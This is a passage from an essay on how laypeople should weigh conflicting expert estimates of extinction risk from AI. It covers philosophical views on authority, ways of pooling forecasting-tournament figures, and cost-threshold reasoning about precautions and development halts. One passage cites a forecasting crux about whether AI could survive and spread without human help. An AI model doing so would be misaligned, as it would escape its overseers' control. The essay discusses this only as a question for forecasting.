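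The main argument for adopting an authority's view outright comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If a listener knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does but only gives its view extra weight, she will still sometimes overrule it, and in those cases she will go wrong at her own, higher rate. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²), while rats choose green every time and are right in 75%.

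In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey rejects both the argument and the conclusion. The rats' success shows at most that a listener should always side with the authority. The listener could do that by giving the authority's view enough weight to outweigh her other reasons every time, without setting those reasons aside. An even better policy would be to follow the authority unless its claim is highly doubtful, and she would need her own background knowledge to judge that.

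Zagzebski argues that if a doctor gave a patient absurd advice, such as to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient could stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice sounds absurd only because the patient compares it with everything else she knows, which is the weighing that pre-emption forbids. People who grew up in a cult may not find its leader's claims absurd, and on Zagzebski's theory their trust in him could be rational. Listeners who later lose faith in an authority are also badly placed, because they never collected any evidence of their own.

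Her most important objection for disputes about AI concerns two authorities who contradict each other. If Hinton's word and LeCun's word each replaced all of a listener's other reasons, the listener would have no reason left to choose one over the other. The man in *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* who changed his mind when Hinton spoke out came close to letting Hinton's word replace all his other reasons, and he could as easily have heard LeCun first.

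Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others. Jurors already do this when each side calls its own expert witness. An adviser should also be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist gives a patient a diagnosis that a competent colleague passed on without details. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist can't say what the scans showed, and Lackey thinks an expert should not assert something on that basis. Executives who repeat a probability from their safety team are in a similar position if they can't explain how the team arrived at it.

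She also thinks advisers are easier to identify than authorities, because laypeople can tell who explains the subject clearly and listens to objections even when they can't tell who is right. That is true, but it helps them understand the dispute more than settle it, because experts can be right or wrong about extinction whether they are patient and open-minded or dogmatic.

### How much to trust one's own reasoning

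The doctor and researcher Gregory Lewis takes a position closer to Elga's in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argues that people should base their final opinion on what the best-placed people believe, and count their own view as one among many, with no extra weight for being theirs. They can still say how things look "by my lights", as long as they keep that separate from what they believe all things considered. Hinton's two sets of numbers follow this pattern. Keeping them separate also prevents double counting, because a colleague can use the first set to see what Hinton's own reasoning adds, without other people's opinions mixed in.

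Yudkowsky argued against such modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book published the same autumn. He thinks the case for deferring to a field depends on whether people in it gain by getting the answer right. The market price of a widely traded share is very hard to beat because anyone who notices an error can make money by correcting it, but central bankers get no such reward. Yudkowsky had agreed with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and he thinks Japan's better results after the bank changed course in 2013 vindicated them.

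Yudkowsky's test weakens the case for deferring to AI researchers about extinction, since nobody has ever earned anything by estimating that risk correctly. It weakens the case for trusting anyone's own estimate just as much, including Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The Bank of Japan example is also limited because Yudkowsky was choosing between groups of economists, not working out monetary policy by himself. Lewis's rule is incomplete too, because someone still has to decide who the best-placed people are, and much of the dispute about extinction is over that question.

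Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced much lower figures from both specialists and superforecasters. He wants people who doubt the moon landing to defer to experts, so he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to do so himself. But some of the sceptical arguments that participants reported seemed poor to him. He lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25%, roughly a third of the way to the specialists' figure. The equal weight view would require a larger change, though reading the arguments gave him a reason of the kind Kelly allows for moving less.

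### Two ways to pool the tournament's estimates

A layperson who has no estimate of her own can simply combine the published figures. The tournament's median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten notes that "extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. People often confuse these figures with those for extinction from all causes, which were 6% and 1% respectively. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, seems to have done so at one point in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

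Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is the plain average:

(3% + 0.38%) ÷ 2 = 1.69%

Another common rule is the geometric mean of the odds. It starts by turning each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The specialists' odds are 3 ÷ 97, or 0.03093, and the superforecasters' are 0.38 ÷ 99.62, or 0.003814. The next step is to multiply the two and take the square root:

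√(0.03093 × 0.003814) ≈ 0.01086

Turned back into a probability, this is 0.01086 ÷ 1.01086, or about 1.07%.

The second rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives the same result whether the forecasts are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose both groups accept that some event is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The specialists would move to 23.6% and the superforecasters to 3.7%, for an average of 13.6%. Averaging first and then updating the 1.69% would give 14.7%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.8% in either order.

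Its weakness is that a single forecast of exactly zero overrides all the others, because a probability of zero means odds of zero, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. If 99 forecasters said 10% and one said zero, the pooled figure would be zero. Suppose only two people answer a question, one says 10%, and the other says "zero" without making clear how literally to take it.

| What the second person means | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
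|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1 in a million | 5.00% | 0.03% |
| Exactly zero | 5% | 0% |

The average hardly changes, while the other rule depends almost entirely on a distinction that few people consider when answering. Even practised forecasters may struggle with that distinction, given how far the public's estimates fell when people answered in odds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee guessed that the answer format would affect specialists and superforecasters less. A reader pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates a thousandfold.

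Huang did state a probability of 0%, but his figure concerns 2030 and doesn't belong in a pool of forecasts for 2100. LeCun's "no chance", reported in Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, doesn't belong there either, because he was answering the claim that AI will kill everyone within three years. If the specialists' 3% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, any three-year period would account for only about 0.1%, which many people would call no chance in conversation.

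Both calculations give the two groups equal weight. Weighting them by past performance would be better, but nobody has a relevant record. Opinions that share a source should also count for less. The specialists' median depends partly on whom the institute recruited. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A more representative group of specialists might have given a lower figure, though nobody can say by how much.

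### What an average hides

No group in the tournament believed 1.69%. It is the right figure for someone who thinks each group has an even chance of being correct, but someone who has studied the subject could also settle on it, and the two would respond very differently to news.

The institute's later study of worried experts and sceptics shows this more clearly. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the worried side started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The plain average of those is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%, so the choice of rule changes the answer sevenfold. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried participants 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

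One of their cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could survive and spread without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose the worried side had given it a 25% chance, 25 times the sceptics' figure. If an evaluator then made such a finding, an onlooker who had thought the two sides equally likely to be right should become 96% confident in the worried side. A single pooled estimate of the risk conceals how much depends on this one observation. The onlooker's would rise from 12.6% to about 24% after the finding, but fall only to about 11% if 2030 passed without one.

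Forecasts on unrelated subjects also suggest two rival views of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to do the same for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Karger suspects that part of the disagreement is about how fragile civilisation is and how well governments respond to danger. If so, a discovery about neural networks would settle only part of the disagreement.

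### Why the two groups did not persuade each other

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on. The tournament's participants would have ended with the same figure if they had met these conditions. But few changed their minds, even among the most active, although the institute paid bonuses for persuading others.

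Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, particularly on distant questions, where no result would prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster. An analyst could give those participants more weight and get a lower pooled estimate, but predicting other people's answers about extinction takes a different skill from forecasting extinction itself.

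Participants gave more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the discussion covered 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few cruxes. Many superforecasters he met thought recent progress was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others said that written comments, sometimes answered a week later, were a poor way to argue about something so complicated. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

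These faults probably mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation. In the later study, people spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject and still hardly converged, although Karger thinks they largely understood one another's arguments by the end. The tournament's groups also had large gaps between them on events that have never happened, but were much closer where there was plenty of past data. Specialists put the risk from natural pandemics at 8% and superforecasters put it at 4%, and the two groups broadly agreed about global warming.

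If each group had regarded the other as its peers, then under the equal weight view both should have moved to somewhere between 1% and 2%. Evidently most participants did not. An outsider who splits the difference therefore treats the groups more equally than they treated each other. She can defend this on the grounds that she has less reason than they do to favour either side.

### When an authority's word is enough

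A pooled figure is still only the best use of an unsettled dispute. For a layperson to treat a question as settled by authority, six conditions should hold:

- The claim is exact enough that everyone means the same thing by it.
- The people who vouch for it have the right skills and have seen the evidence.
- They include people whose interests are opposed, or who at least gain nothing from the claim.
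- Some of them reached their view independently of the others.
- They have a good record on questions of the same kind.
- No strong direct evidence against the claim is waiting for an answer.

A claim can meet these conditions to different degrees, and one that falls slightly short on a single condition may still be safe to accept. Google DeepMind's result at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad meets all of them well. The company said that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own graders marked the solutions, and its president confirmed the score. The graders had years of practice with such proofs and did not work for Google. The company also published the solutions, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes.

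The score was confirmed, but the Olympiad's organisers said at the time that they could not verify how much computing power AI companies had used or whether people had helped. Anyone who accepts that the model worked alone within the time limit is relying on Google's word.

OpenAI claimed the same score in 2025, but it had recruited the graders, who were former medallists, itself. Companies later claimed perfect scores on the 2026 problems. Suppose a company would announce a perfect score 95% of the time if its solutions deserved one, and 15% of the time if they contained a gap that a strict marker would penalise. Its announcement would have a likelihood ratio of about 6, which would raise a 50% probability that the solutions deserved a perfect score to 86%. If official graders would miss such a gap only 1% of the time, their confirmation would have a ratio of 95 and raise the same 50% to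 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a perfect score marked only by the company claiming it can deserve less confidence than an officially graded 35.

A claimed perfect score is still likely to be right, since models had come close a year earlier and many people can check a published proof. A reader who needs to be sure can look for the organisers' confirmation or for checks by mathematicians with no tie to the company, but the forecast of extinction can't be checked in these ways.

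| Condition | Google DeepMind's score, 2025 | A perfect score marked by the company, 2026 | Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Yes: 35 points of 42 | Yes, if it states the time allowed and any human help | Only within a single survey or tournament |
| Skilled and informed sources | Official graders who read the proofs | Skilled, perhaps, but chosen by the company | Experts on parts of the question only |
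| Agreement across opposed interests | Yes | Not until rivals or outsiders have checked | No |
| Some independence | Yes | Little | Some |
| Relevant record | Long experience of marking | Depends on the graders | None |
| No unanswered evidence against | None known | Outsiders can look for gaps if the proofs are public | Serious arguments on both sides |

Huang said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right, and Hinton largely agrees, since he says that nobody can calculate the risk of an unprecedented technology. But Huang has no test or record behind his own estimate of 0% either, and zero is a much stronger claim than a rough 10% because it leaves no room for error.

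### Acting while the question stays open

People often have to decide what to do about a risk before anyone knows how large it is. It then helps to ask how likely the disaster would have to be for a given precaution to be worth its cost:

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ (size of the loss × share of the loss it prevents)

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 1,000, and the safeguard would cut the expected loss by 20%. The safeguard is then worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.2), or 0.5%. The specialists' estimate of 3% justifies it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% does not. If the safeguard cut the expected loss by half, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and both estimates would justify it.

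| The safeguard cuts the loss by | Threshold | Expected saving if the risk is 3% | Expected saving if the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 6 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 15 | 1.9 |

In the second row, people can agree on a policy even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of eight, so there is no need to find out which authority is right. In the first row, the policy depends on which authority is right, but an undecided reader can still decide because both pooled figures, 1.69% and 1.07%, are above the 0.5% threshold. In a weighted arithmetic average, the specialists' view needs a weight of only about 5% to bring the result up to that threshold.

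The tournament's participants similarly came to agree on priorities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought the danger was small, but apparently also thought the world was doing too little about it. When they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on these threats, they ended up putting nuclear weapons first.

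#### "Experts disagree, so wait"

Waiting makes sense if the answer will arrive soon and could change the decision. Suppose a reader is considering the safeguard with the 0.5% threshold and thinks the 3% and 0.38% figures are equally likely to be right. If she buys it now, she can expect to save 3.38 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 2.38. If she could first learn which figure was right, she would buy only if it was 3%, for a net gain of 5. There is a 50% chance of that by her estimate, so her expected gain would be 2.5. Learning the answer before deciding is therefore worth 0.12 to her, about an eighth of the safeguard's price.

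She has no protection while she waits. If the danger is spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, she loses about 0.04 for each year she waits, so she should wait only if she expects the answer within about three years. That seems unlikely, because in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, resolving even the best short-term crux would have closed very little of the gap. If the danger comes mostly in the next decade, as Hinton's figures imply, she has even less time.

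She gains nothing by waiting to buy the safeguard that halves the loss, because she would buy it whichever group turned out to be right. Waiting is more attractive when a precaution is expensive and hard to reverse, or when an inexpensive test will soon produce results. We can't tell which of these situations we are in just from knowing that experts disagree.

#### "Experts disagree, so stop"

The opposite argument is that because experts disagree, development should halt until they agree it is safe. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the disagreement is a sign of an immature field, and that it would be reckless to let such a field build something that might kill everyone. But halting development is a precaution that usually has serious drawbacks, since it delays medicines and other benefits.

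Suppose a worldwide halt would cost 20 units and prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000. The threshold is then 2.5%. The specialists' estimate is above this and both pooled estimates are below it. If a single company stopped while its rivals carried on, it might prevent only 10% of the loss. At the same cost, the threshold would be 20%, which is higher than almost every estimate in the tournament. People who favour a coordinated halt but oppose a unilateral one may therefore be consistent.

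The result also depends on how bad one thinks extinction would be. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might put the loss at 10,000 instead of 1,000, which would lower the threshold for the worldwide halt to 0.25%. Even the superforecasters' figure would then justify it. So two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about stopping because of their values.

Geo News reports Hinton's argument that even a relatively small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because nobody could undo it. That is a good reason to treat the loss as very large. But treating it as unlimited would push the threshold for acting towards zero and justify any precaution against any imaginable danger, including precautions with catastrophic risks of their own. Anyone who argues this way still needs to say what the precaution's downsides are, how much of the danger it would remove,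 and how improbable the danger would have to be for them to abandon the precaution.
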